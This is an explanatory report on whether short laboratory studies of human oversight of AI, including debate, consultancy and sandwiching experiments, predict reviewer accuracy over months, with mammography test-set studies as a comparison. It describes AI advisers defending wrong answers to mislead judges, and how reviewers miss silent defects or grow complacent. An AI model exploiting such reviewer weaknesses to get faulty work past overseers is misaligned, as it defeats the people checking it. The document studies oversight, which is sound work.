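# Do short laboratory tests of AI oversight predict how accurate reviewers are over months of work?

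## What would it mean for a short test to predict months of work?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or proposes and can refuse it. A reviewer decides whether to accept or reject each output. A typical reviewer in 2026 is a software engineer. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, writes a change to a company's code, and the engineer reads the change and either merges it or sends it back. The engineer may review one change after another for years.

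Developers lean heavily on such people. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, and human developers then review it. The AI share stood at 25% in October 2024. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. And 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, so the human reviewer is not a fixture everywhere.)

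People also review AI output during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to train it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. *Article 14* applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and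 to the systems under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The period of use can last for years, while most experiments on oversight observe each person for one or a few sittings.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Ordinary review is based on the assumption that a careful enough reviewer could spot the fault. That assumption is less safe once the AI knows more than the reviewer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that remains effective after models reach roughly human-level performance across tasks.

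To test such a method before those models exist, Bowman and colleagues build on "sandwiching", a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model beats ordinary people but experts beat the model. The ordinary people then use the oversight method to try to get reliable answers out of the model, without help from the experts. At the end, the experts grade the result or, more simply, the researchers check it against an answer key. This grading depends on someone knowing the right answers, which may not be the case in the situation the experiment stands in for.

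Debate is an oversight method in which two AIs or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater who makes a false claim is easy to beat. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who can directly check only problems in the class NP could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger, by judging a debate between perfect players. The analogy assumes that the judge never gets bored.

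Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. One adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust. The adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer will be wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions for as long as seems worthwhile.

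Consultancy is the more familiar situation outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. But people rarely keep using a tool that is wrong half the time, so the odds outside the laboratory are different. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore study "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whichever answer it favours, and they tell participants that the model is usually but not always correct.

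*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves guarantees against a dishonest AI. These guarantees depend on two error rates that whoever applies the method must supply: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. If a company measures both rates in an afternoon and relies on the guarantee for a year, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that the rates haven't changed.

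### How to score a reviewer

Here, an output is faulty if the reviewer ought to reject it, and sound otherwise. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags (in cancer screening, the share of cancers for which the reader recalls the patient). Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer lets through. Prevalence is a property of the workload, the share of all outputs that are faulty.

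Neither proportion means much alone, because a reviewer can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything or 100% specificity by flagging nothing. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments, has separate measures for how well people distinguish the two kinds of case and how readily they flag cases.

The model behind it is simple. Each case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Sound cases produce a bell curve of suspicion levels, and faulty cases produce another bell curve, further to the right. The curves overlap, because some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them.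 Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, give the formulas:

d' = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

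For example, a reviewer might see 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, flag 84 of the faulty ones and pass 84 of the sound ones. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.84, and 1 − specificity is 0.16, so d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is −½ × (1 − 1) = 0. The two curves are two standard deviations apart, and the reviewer has no bias toward flagging or passing. A d' of 0 would mean the reviewer can't tell faulty cases from sound ones. A positive c would mean the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a case and so flags fewer.

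If the same person becomes more reluctant to flag and moves the threshold up by one standard deviation, sensitivity drops to 50% and specificity rises to about 98%. Half the faults now get through, although the reviewer can tell good work from bad as well as before. d' is still about 2, while c is now about 1.

That example also shows how the most natural score, the percentage of correct decisions, can mislead. With equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, the balanced reviewer scores 84% and the reluctant one 74%. If each then reviews 10,000 cases, with 1% of them faulty, the balanced reviewer catches 84 of the 100 faults, wrongly flags 1,584 sound cases, and still scores 84%. The reluctant one catches only 50 faults but wrongly flags just 198 sound cases, and scores about 97.5%. Someone who approves everything unread scores 99%. The ranking of two reviewers can therefore reverse between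 a test and a job just because the mix of cases changed.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d' is independent of the reviewer's readiness to flag only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no decisions alone. They need graded answers, such as ratings from "certainly faulty" to "certainly sound". Psychologists often say "sensitivity" when they mean d', and use "hit rate" for what medicine calls sensitivity.

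### Time on task and time in role

"Over time" can refer to time on task or time in role. Time on task is the minutes or hours of continuous work since the last break. Time in role is the weeks, months or years a person has spent doing the same reviewing job. When an engineer in her third year as a reviewer starts work on a Monday morning, her time on task is zero and her time in role is more than two years.

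Researchers can measure time on task from ordinary work records. For example, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count how many women's mammograms an expert has examined since the last break, and treat 20 minutes or more without a recorded decision as a break. To measure time in role, researchers need records that follow the same person for much longer.

Hours of continuous work and months in the role could affect reviewers' accuracy in different ways. A vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare signals as time on task grows, and a break might reverse it. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. It grows with experience of the system, so it could keep building over months even if reviewers are well rested. Reviewers might also get better with practice. Researchers can learn something about the first hours of continuous work from a long afternoon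 in the laboratory, but participants gain very little time in the role. In the human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged a single debate, so both continuous work and time in the role were close to zero.

### Four things that "predict" can mean

When somebody says that a short test predicts performance on the job, they may be making any of these claims:

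1. Same average accuracy: if reviewers catch 84% of faults in the test, they catch about 84% at work.
2. Same ranking of reviewers: the people who do best in the test do best at work, whatever the scores.
3. Same ranking of oversight methods: if reviewers judge better with debate than with consultancy in the test, they also do so at work.
4. Same course over time: accuracy rises, holds or falls over the months as it did between the start and the end of the test.

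A short test has to predict different things for different decisions. A company that wants to state how many faults its reviewers will miss needs the test to predict their average accuracy. If it only wants to hire the better half of its applicants, the test only has to rank them correctly. An AI laboratory choosing between debate and consultancy needs the test to identify the better method, even if it gets the average accuracy wrong. Someone deciding how often to retrain or rotate staff needs it to predict how accuracy changes over time.

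The invented figures below describe three reviewers on a six-month job who use debate for half their cases and consultancy for the other half. Researchers score the reviewers in the first month and the last. Each figure is the percentage of correct decisions on an even mix of faulty and sound cases, so differences in how common faults are don't affect the figures.

| | Test, first half | Test, second half | Job, month 1 | Job, month 6 |
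|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 85 | 84 | 66 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Carla | 75 | 75 | 86 | 84 |
| All three, with debate | 85 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| All three, with consultancy | 75 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| All three, all cases | 80 | 80 | 85 | 75 |

The team averages 80% in the test and 80% across the two job months, and debate beats consultancy by ten points throughout. The test therefore predicts the team's average and the advantage of debate, but not how the reviewers rank. Ana came top in the test but is the least accurate of the three at work, averaging 75%, while Carla has gone from last to first with 85%. Scores also stayed level during the test, so they didn't predict the ten-point fall between month 1 and month 6.

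Conversely, if every reviewer scored 15 points lower at work than in the test, whichever method they used, the test would predict both rankings perfectly but overestimate average accuracy by 15 points.

Chance can also make rankings of reviewers unreliable. If a reviewer's true sensitivity is 84% and the test contains 50 faulty cases, the measured sensitivity has a standard error of about five points, so a five-point gap between two reviewers is weak evidence that one is better. Sensitivity is no easier to measure on the job, because at a prevalence of 1% a reviewer has to check about 5,000 cases to encounter 50 faulty ones, which takes about six months at 40 cases a day.

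The ranking of methods depends on whether time affects both methods alike. Suppose only two figures in the table were different, and the reviewers in month 6 scored 65% with debate and 85% with consultancy. The team's average would stay the same, and every individual's score could too, but consultancy would now win over the whole job, by 82.5% to 77.5%. This could happen if reading two sides of an argument is tiring and people begin to skim. It is about as easy to imagine time favoring debate, because judges in a consultancy hear from only one adviser and might come to trust that adviser too much, while a debate always has an opponent to object. We can't tell from the definitions alone which of these is more likely.

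## What did the oversight experiments measure, and for how long?

In the main experiments on scalable oversight, each person spent a total of between a few minutes and about a working week judging answers or arguments. One team collected judgments over six months, but its judges worked part-time and irregularly. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether a method of oversight works at all, so they had little reason to follow anyone for longer.

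### Help from a chat model

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The other five answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Everyone answered 100 four-option questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 alone.

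On its own, the assistant answered 57% of the MMLU questions and 59% of the QuALITY questions correctly. People working alone scored 57% and 49%. People working with the assistant did better than either alone, scoring 75% and 77%.

These averages leave out one person from each group who beat the AI unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and so didn't fit the sandwiching design. Participants earned at least $20 an hour whatever their score, and they saw the correct answer after every question.

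### Answer if you know, defer if you don't

Bowman and colleagues noticed that participants cross-examined the assistant. Some asked it for single facts, or cleared the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the chat records and suggested that part of the gain on MMLU may instead have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer to the rest.

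In the MMLU conversations, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached a right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. The gap was wider in a second dataset from Bowman's team, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 respectively. This pattern is what one would expect if most right answers came from people who already knew them or took the assistant's word. It doesn't prove that questioning was useless, since people presumably ask more about harder questions.

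A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose people guess at random among the four options whenever they don't know the answer. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. Now they pass the other 57% of the questions to the assistant and accept whatever it says. If it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, the pair's accuracy is:

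0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4%. The calculation matches this figure partly by luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the assistant too, and people are sometimes wrong about what they know. Still, the calculation assumes that people never catch the assistant's mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy, and participants could check the assistant's quotations against the story. So participants probably did some real checking.

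The strategy helps less as models improve, because the pair does better than the assistant alone only on questions that the person knows and the assistant gets wrong. In the calculation, the assistant gets 43% of the questions wrong and the person knows 43% of those, or about 18% of the test. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the share would be about 2%, and if the assistant knew everything the person knows, it would be zero. The person would still accept every mistake outside their own knowledge, which are the mistakes scalable oversight is supposed to catch.

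A score that people earn by already knowing the answers might hold up well over months, since someone who knows an answer in week one will probably still know it in week thirty. Cross-examining an assistant takes effort, which people might stop making. If a test's score combines prior knowledge with careful checking, it gives little idea of how much checking people did and could later stop doing.

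### An assistant that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that few laypeople could answer. Each question had two options, and the AI's answer was wrong 25% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, answered four questions each. The main task took a median of 29 minutes, and each person received £18.16. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation with the AI to 71% after it. But the AI alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

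Each participant saw exactly one question that the AI got wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer to it. This sensitivity of 37.5% overstates how well participants caught the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 12 more, the participants had apparently entered the right answer by mistake, already known it, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. The other 40 participants, or 21% of the 192, found the answer by spotting contradictions or piecing together what the AI told them.

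Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy rose no more than the others' did, but they did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong.

In the second, longer experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, and ten people who never saw an AI answer also scored 73%. By the end of their research, participants had become more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

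### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University: 12 members of the debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. They served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about stories from QuALITY, and judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

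The consultancy results also show that judges' readiness to flag an answer can change with the adviser. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges caught 60% of wrong answers (their sensitivity). If half the consultants were honest, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers (their specificity). In signal detection terms, these rates give a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.5, so the judges leaned towards accepting the consultant's answer.

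With GPT-4 as the consultant, the judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers and accepted 74% of the right ones. That gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.2, so they now leaned towards rejecting. GPT-4 lied unconvincingly, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges still doubted it when it was honest. Whatever the reason, a criterion measured with one adviser may not apply to the next, even if the judges come from the same small group.

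In a debate experiment, the judge has to pick one of two answers and can't simply let something through. The score therefore measures how well the judge tells the right answer from the wrong one, but not any reluctance to flag problems that a reviewer might develop at work.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had the models generate 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two options. The stronger arguments may explain why debate beat consultancy here but not in Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 sessions, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

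*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, whereas people judging fiction they haven't read start without an opinion. Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71%, while consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56%.

Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy under consultancy barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished only nine points higher, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

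Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, both among people who judged a single case and among people who judged for dozens of hours. This is mild evidence that debate's advantage doesn't depend on the judges being new to the task. But both comparisons used a consultant who was wrong half the time, and the share of wrong answers can itself change how people judge. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

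### The designs side by side

The table covers the six experiments whose durations and accuracy can be compared. The hours for Khan and colleagues are an average per person, based on more than 1,000 hours of judging shared among 21 to 30 people. The number of sessions for Michael and colleagues is also an average.

| Experiment | Judges | Work per judge | Wrong answers from the adviser | Selection, feedback and pay | Accuracy |
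|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10 hired, 8 analysed | 100 questions with AI, 100 without | 41–43% | Best performer in each group left out; answer shown after each question; at least $20 an hour | 75–77% with AI, 49–57% alone |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers | About 22 sessions, between February and August 2023; length of a sitting not reported | 50% | Mostly experienced debaters; answer shown after each session; hourly pay | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
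| Khan and colleagues | 30 recruited, 21 kept | About 35–50 hours | 50% | Selected for agreement with other judges and good explanations | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 Prolific users | 4 questions in about half an hour | 25% | Feedback on answers not reported; £18.16 | 71% (AI alone 75%) |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 freelancers | 48 questions, about 16 hours over several weeks; exact number of weeks not reported | 25% | Chosen after a short trial; feedback on answers not reported; $840 or more | 73–74% (AI alone 75%) |
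| Carro and colleagues | 507 Prolific users | 1 debate or consultancy | 50% | First language English, good record on Prolific | Debate 58%, consultancy 49% |

Bowman et al. and Michael et al. both told their judges the right answer after every case. Michael et al. did so to help judges learn from their mistakes, but acknowledge that a debate system in practical use may not be able to do the same. An engineer who approves a faulty change may hear about it weeks later, or never. Someone who gets constant feedback has a good chance of noticing that they have begun to trust an adviser too much, so a study with feedback could miss a decline in accuracy that would happen without it.

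How judges are selected affects average accuracy. Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 recruits, and Recchia and colleagues took only freelancers who had done a small version of the task reliably. A company that assigns all its engineers to review gets a wider range of people. The ten unassisted participants in Recchia and colleagues' study scored from 50% to 90%.

### Did the judges change as they went along?

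Bowman and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's work with the assistant. Five of the eight people improved, and the average gain was 0.7%. With eight people and 50 questions in each half, this average has a standard error of about three points from chance alone, so a real change of five points in either direction would fit the data. Each person answered only 100 questions with the assistant and saw the right answer after each one.

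Michael and colleagues had the best chance to see whether judges' accuracy changed over time, since some of their judges took part for months. They report how judges differed from each other, but not whether the same judge got better or worse. This would be hard to work out from their data because they began with debates in February, introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, and the group of participants changed during the study.

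The comparison therefore mixes the effect of method with the effect of time. Judges had months of practice at human debates before their first consultancy, which could account for part of debate's lead. The order could also have reduced that lead, because by June the judges had plenty of general experience with people making deliberately false claims about science fiction. Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual judges, and debate stayed narrowly ahead (p = 0.049), but they did not adjust for how many sessions a judge had already done.

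Recchia and colleagues' second experiment would suit a comparison of early and late answers much better. Each freelancer got the 48 questions in a random order, so hard questions had no tendency to come first or last. The published analyses compare confidence before and after research on the same question, and they compare two waves of participants, but they don't compare the first questions with the last ones. (A comparison would also have to deal with substitutes, whom the rules allowed. At least one freelancer handed the job to somebody else.)

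The ranking of the methods changed between the two waves. In the first wave, people with the AI-written suggestions did slightly worse than people without them, 72% against 74%. Before the second wave, Recchia and colleagues added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and loosened the rules on how long to search. People with the suggestions then scored 75%, against 74% for people without them, a difference well within chance. The second wave had only 39 people, so the change in ranking may be noise. But if a change in pay and instructions can remove the difference between two methods, months on the job might too.

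These experiments were too short to show much about how reviewers' accuracy changes with time in the job, however well they are analysed. Sixteen hours is two working days, and Khan and colleagues' judges each did about a week of work. A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day would finish 48 questions early on the second day.

Some of the mistakes look like the kind that could become more common over months of work. Michael and colleagues went through the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The scoring system gave judges a small penalty for each extra round, and the researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round, which they hadn't allowed for, also discouraged judges from continuing.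 If so, bored or tired judges would stop even sooner than these judges, who were keen debaters ranked on a leaderboard.

### Reviewing a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a software reviewer's job than picking one of two answers. In the study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. On each task, the agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks before merging, or code that visibly failed those checks. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, heart signals and on-screen actions.

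Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many felt highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of it but misread it. A debate judge is somewhat protected from this kind of error because the judge knows from the start that one of the two answers is wrong, while a code reviewer isn't told that there is anything to find.

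Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said that a visible failure, such as a citation of an article that didn't exist, had led them to check more carefully. The researchers couldn't establish whether the extra care lasted. That would matter a great deal over months of work, since visible failures might keep reminding people to pay attention, or people might go back to skimming within hours.

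Other recent work on overseeing coding agents has also been brief. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) concerns a tool for following what an agent does to a project. In one remote session, participants did three 15-minute tasks and then took a comprehension test of about 20 minutes. They received $40 in gift cards or credit.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a somewhat longer trial, in which ten experienced researchers and developers used a review tool on their own projects for three days. This trial collected spoken feedback about how well they felt they understood the agent's changes. The accuracy figures come from a separate exercise in which each person did six short reviews. They got 58 of the 60 right, so the results can show almost no improvement or decline in anyone's accuracy.

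### What AI judges can't stand in for

Researchers can collect far more judgments, and more cheaply, by using AI judges. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with weak language models and compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on many tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is another study with AI judges.

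Such studies can show whether a debate contains enough information for a weaker judge to find the truth, but not how people change over months. A model judge in these experiments normally starts every case in the same state, so even if it makes 75,000 decisions, each is in effect its first. It doesn't get tired, lose interest or come to trust a debater after a thousand honest arguments. A researcher could give it a record of its earlier cases, but its response to that record might not match how the same history would affect a person.

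AI judges cannot safely replace human judges, even for a single case. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised human accuracy by 16 points. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and no beliefs planted in advance, accuracy fell from 85% before the debate to 79% after it, though that drop could be chance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, it rose from 85% to 90%.

### Why the experimenters kept it short

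Short sessions give experimenters more control. Carro and colleagues let each participant judge only one debate so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict, and they limited debaters to 100 words per turn to keep the judges' attention. Both choices suit a test of whether debate helps an attentive person. But they deliberately remove carry-over between cases and flagging attention, which make up much of what could go wrong in a long job.

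Bowman and colleagues defend simplified experiments as a first step. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of expert graders and did not let participants retrain the model. They expected researchers to drop these simplifications as it became clearer which methods were promising. This order is reasonable because there is little point in paying people to use a method for a year if they can't judge well with it when they are fresh and watched.

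However, results from beginners may also understate how well a method works, which weakens the argument. Michael and colleagues held regular meetings to review failed sessions, and judges learned tactics such as demanding quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Someone who has half an hour to answer four questions has no time to develop such tactics. Recchia and colleagues tried to make up for this by listing successful strategies from Bowman and colleagues' experiment in their instructions, but their participants still did worse than the AI alone.

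Cost is harder to overcome. The basic pay in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment was about $89,000, for roughly two days of work per person. Keeping 106 people on the task full-time for six months at the same hourly rate would cost about $5.6 million. Michael and colleagues, with only 19 participants, needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, largely because of the design, engineering and logistics.

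The supply of cases also limits how long these experiments can run. To score a judge, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Recchia and colleagues needed experts to write or check their questions, and they had to reword existing ones so that participants couldn't find the answers with a search. In the QuALITY experiments, a judge who has heard a debate about a story knows too much to judge a second question about it. Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for their human judges, each about a different story. One person judging 40 cases a day would finish them in five days.

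## Has a short test ever been checked against years of practice?

Researchers have run this check on people who read screening mammograms, the breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms. The reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or return her to routine screening, much as a reviewer rejects or accepts an AI output. Researchers can usually find out later whether the decision was right, because biopsies show which of the serious recalls were cancer and registries record tumours diagnosed over the next year or two. Many readers also take test sets, which are fixed collections of old mammograms with known answers, so researchers can compare a reader's score on a test lasting a few hours with the same reader's results over several years of practice.

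There is no such record for the judges in the debate experiments, so mammography is the closest substitute. It's imperfect because mammogram readers are specialists and, unlike the debate judges, don't hear arguments for an answer.

The mammography studies address two of the four meanings of "predict": whether average accuracy is the same in the test as at work, and whether the same people rank highest in both.

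### Do readers score higher in the test or in the clinic?

A laboratory effect is a difference in performance caused by knowing that the session is a test without consequences. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both groups of films contained more cancers than usual. On average, the clinical decisions on these films had been better than the laboratory ones (p = 0.035). Performance also varied less from reader to reader in the clinic (p < 0.01).

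Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. That help may explain why they did better in the clinic, though they may also have taken more care because a patient's health depended on it.

Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, with a median of 19 years' experience, each re-read 200 mammograms from their own past work. They used the same software and kind of monitor as in the clinic. This time the readers' median overall accuracy, a measure that takes their confidence ratings into account, rose in every test condition. Higher sensitivity seemed to account for most of the rise, although the change in sensitivity alone could have been due to chance.

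The way the researchers chose the films could have produced this result. For each reader, they looked for ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed. (Five readers hadn't missed ten in five years, so they got fewer.) In a full set, the reader's sensitivity in the clinic was therefore always 50%. If a reader has a 70% chance of catching each of these cancers on any reading, the new score will be about 70% even if the reader hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Five other experts read one of the sets twice, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

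The same problem affects two American studies. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms each. They compared the results with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, 80% of which were by radiologists outside the study. Sensitivity was about equal, but specificity was higher in the test (62–69%) than in the clinic (47–62%). The 83 radiologists averaged 91% specificity in ordinary practice, so the test sets must have contained unusually many cancer-free mammograms that had caused a false alarm in the clinic. A new reader would probably judge those more accurately.

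*Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 2000) reprints a study by Rutter and Stephen Taplin of 27 mammographers at a health maintenance organisation in Seattle. They put extra mistakes into the test. The original readers had caught 67% of the cancers in the test, and the 27 mammographers caught 81% on average.

When researchers compare the test with each reader's ordinary caseload instead, readers do better in the clinic. Each pair of figures in this table shows sensitivity, then specificity. The averages for the 27 mammographers come from their published individual results.

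| Comparison | Clinic | Test | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The "laboratory" effect*: same films | – | – | Clinic |
| Soh and colleagues, 2013: same films, same readers | – | – | Test |
| Miglioretti and colleagues: same films, mostly different readers | 73–83%, 47–62% | 72–83%, 62–69% | Test, on specificity |
| Rutter and Taplin: same films, original readers | 67%, 86% | 81%, 84% | Test, on sensitivity |
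| Miglioretti and colleagues: readers' ordinary practice | 87%, 91% | 69%, 74% | Clinic |
| Rutter and Taplin: readers' ordinary practice | 89%, 89% | 81%, 84% | Clinic |

The last two rows mostly reflect harder films in the test. Rutter and Taplin's clinical records contain final decisions, sometimes made after extra images such as magnified views or ultrasound, while the test recorded a judgment from the standard views alone. The test figures for Miglioretti and colleagues in the fifth row are based on a different standard, which counts a recall as correct if an expert panel would also have recalled the woman.

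The studies disagree about the direction of the difference, and the choice of films explains at least as much of the disagreement as the psychology of being tested. If a company tests its reviewers on faults that earlier reviewers missed, it can't quote their catch rate on those faults as the share of faults they catch at work.

Where radiologists take a test seems to matter less than one might expect. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) analysed 562 sessions in which Australian radiologists took 60-case tests at their own workplace or at conference workshops. Overall scores didn't differ between the two settings. Radiologists who read for the national screening programme caught more cancers at workshops (85% against 78%), but people chose where to take the test, and keener readers may go to more conferences. Thirteen programme readers took tests in both settings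 and scored about the same in each. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in either setting, so we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of real consequences.

Some evidence supports the finding that readers differ less in the clinic than in a test. Among Miglioretti and colleagues' radiologists, specificity ranged from 72% to 98% in practice and from 30% to 97% in the test. A test may therefore exaggerate how bad the worst reviewers are. Perhaps recall-rate targets and conversations with colleagues make readers more alike at work, while in a test they follow their own habits. Rutter and Taplin, however, estimated slightly more variation in the clinic, though their readers each saw a different mix of patients.

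### Do the best readers in the test do best at work?

Researchers compare rankings by calculating the correlation between test scores and practice scores. It is 1 if the two line up perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

Rutter and Taplin compared mammographers' performance on 113 test films, including 30 cancers, with their practice records from 1990 to 1994. The mammographers read the test films in late 1994 and early 1995. The correlation between test and practice performance was 0.41 for specificity (95% interval 0.16 to 0.62). For sensitivity, the published article gives a correlation of −0.185 (interval −0.269 to 0.593). Miglioretti and colleagues repeat the negative figure, which has contributed to test sets' poor reputation.

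The minus sign is probably a misprint. The June 1999 manuscript of the article has the same interval with a correlation of +0.185. The middle of the interval is also about +0.16, so an estimate of −0.185 would be oddly close to its lower end.

The article also reports a raw correlation of −0.096, before any statistical adjustment. But some of the mammographers had seen very few cancers in practice. One, who had scored 87% in the test, had seen only two and caught one, for a sensitivity of 50%. Among the 21 mammographers who had seen at least ten cancers in practice, the raw correlation is about +0.17. The study is therefore weak evidence of a weak positive relation, with an interval that ranges from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive.

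Rutter and Taplin also calculated rough equivalents of d' and the criterion. The correlation between test and practice was −0.03 for d' and 0.21 for the criterion. The little that carried over may have been people's readiness to flag, but both intervals are too wide to be sure.

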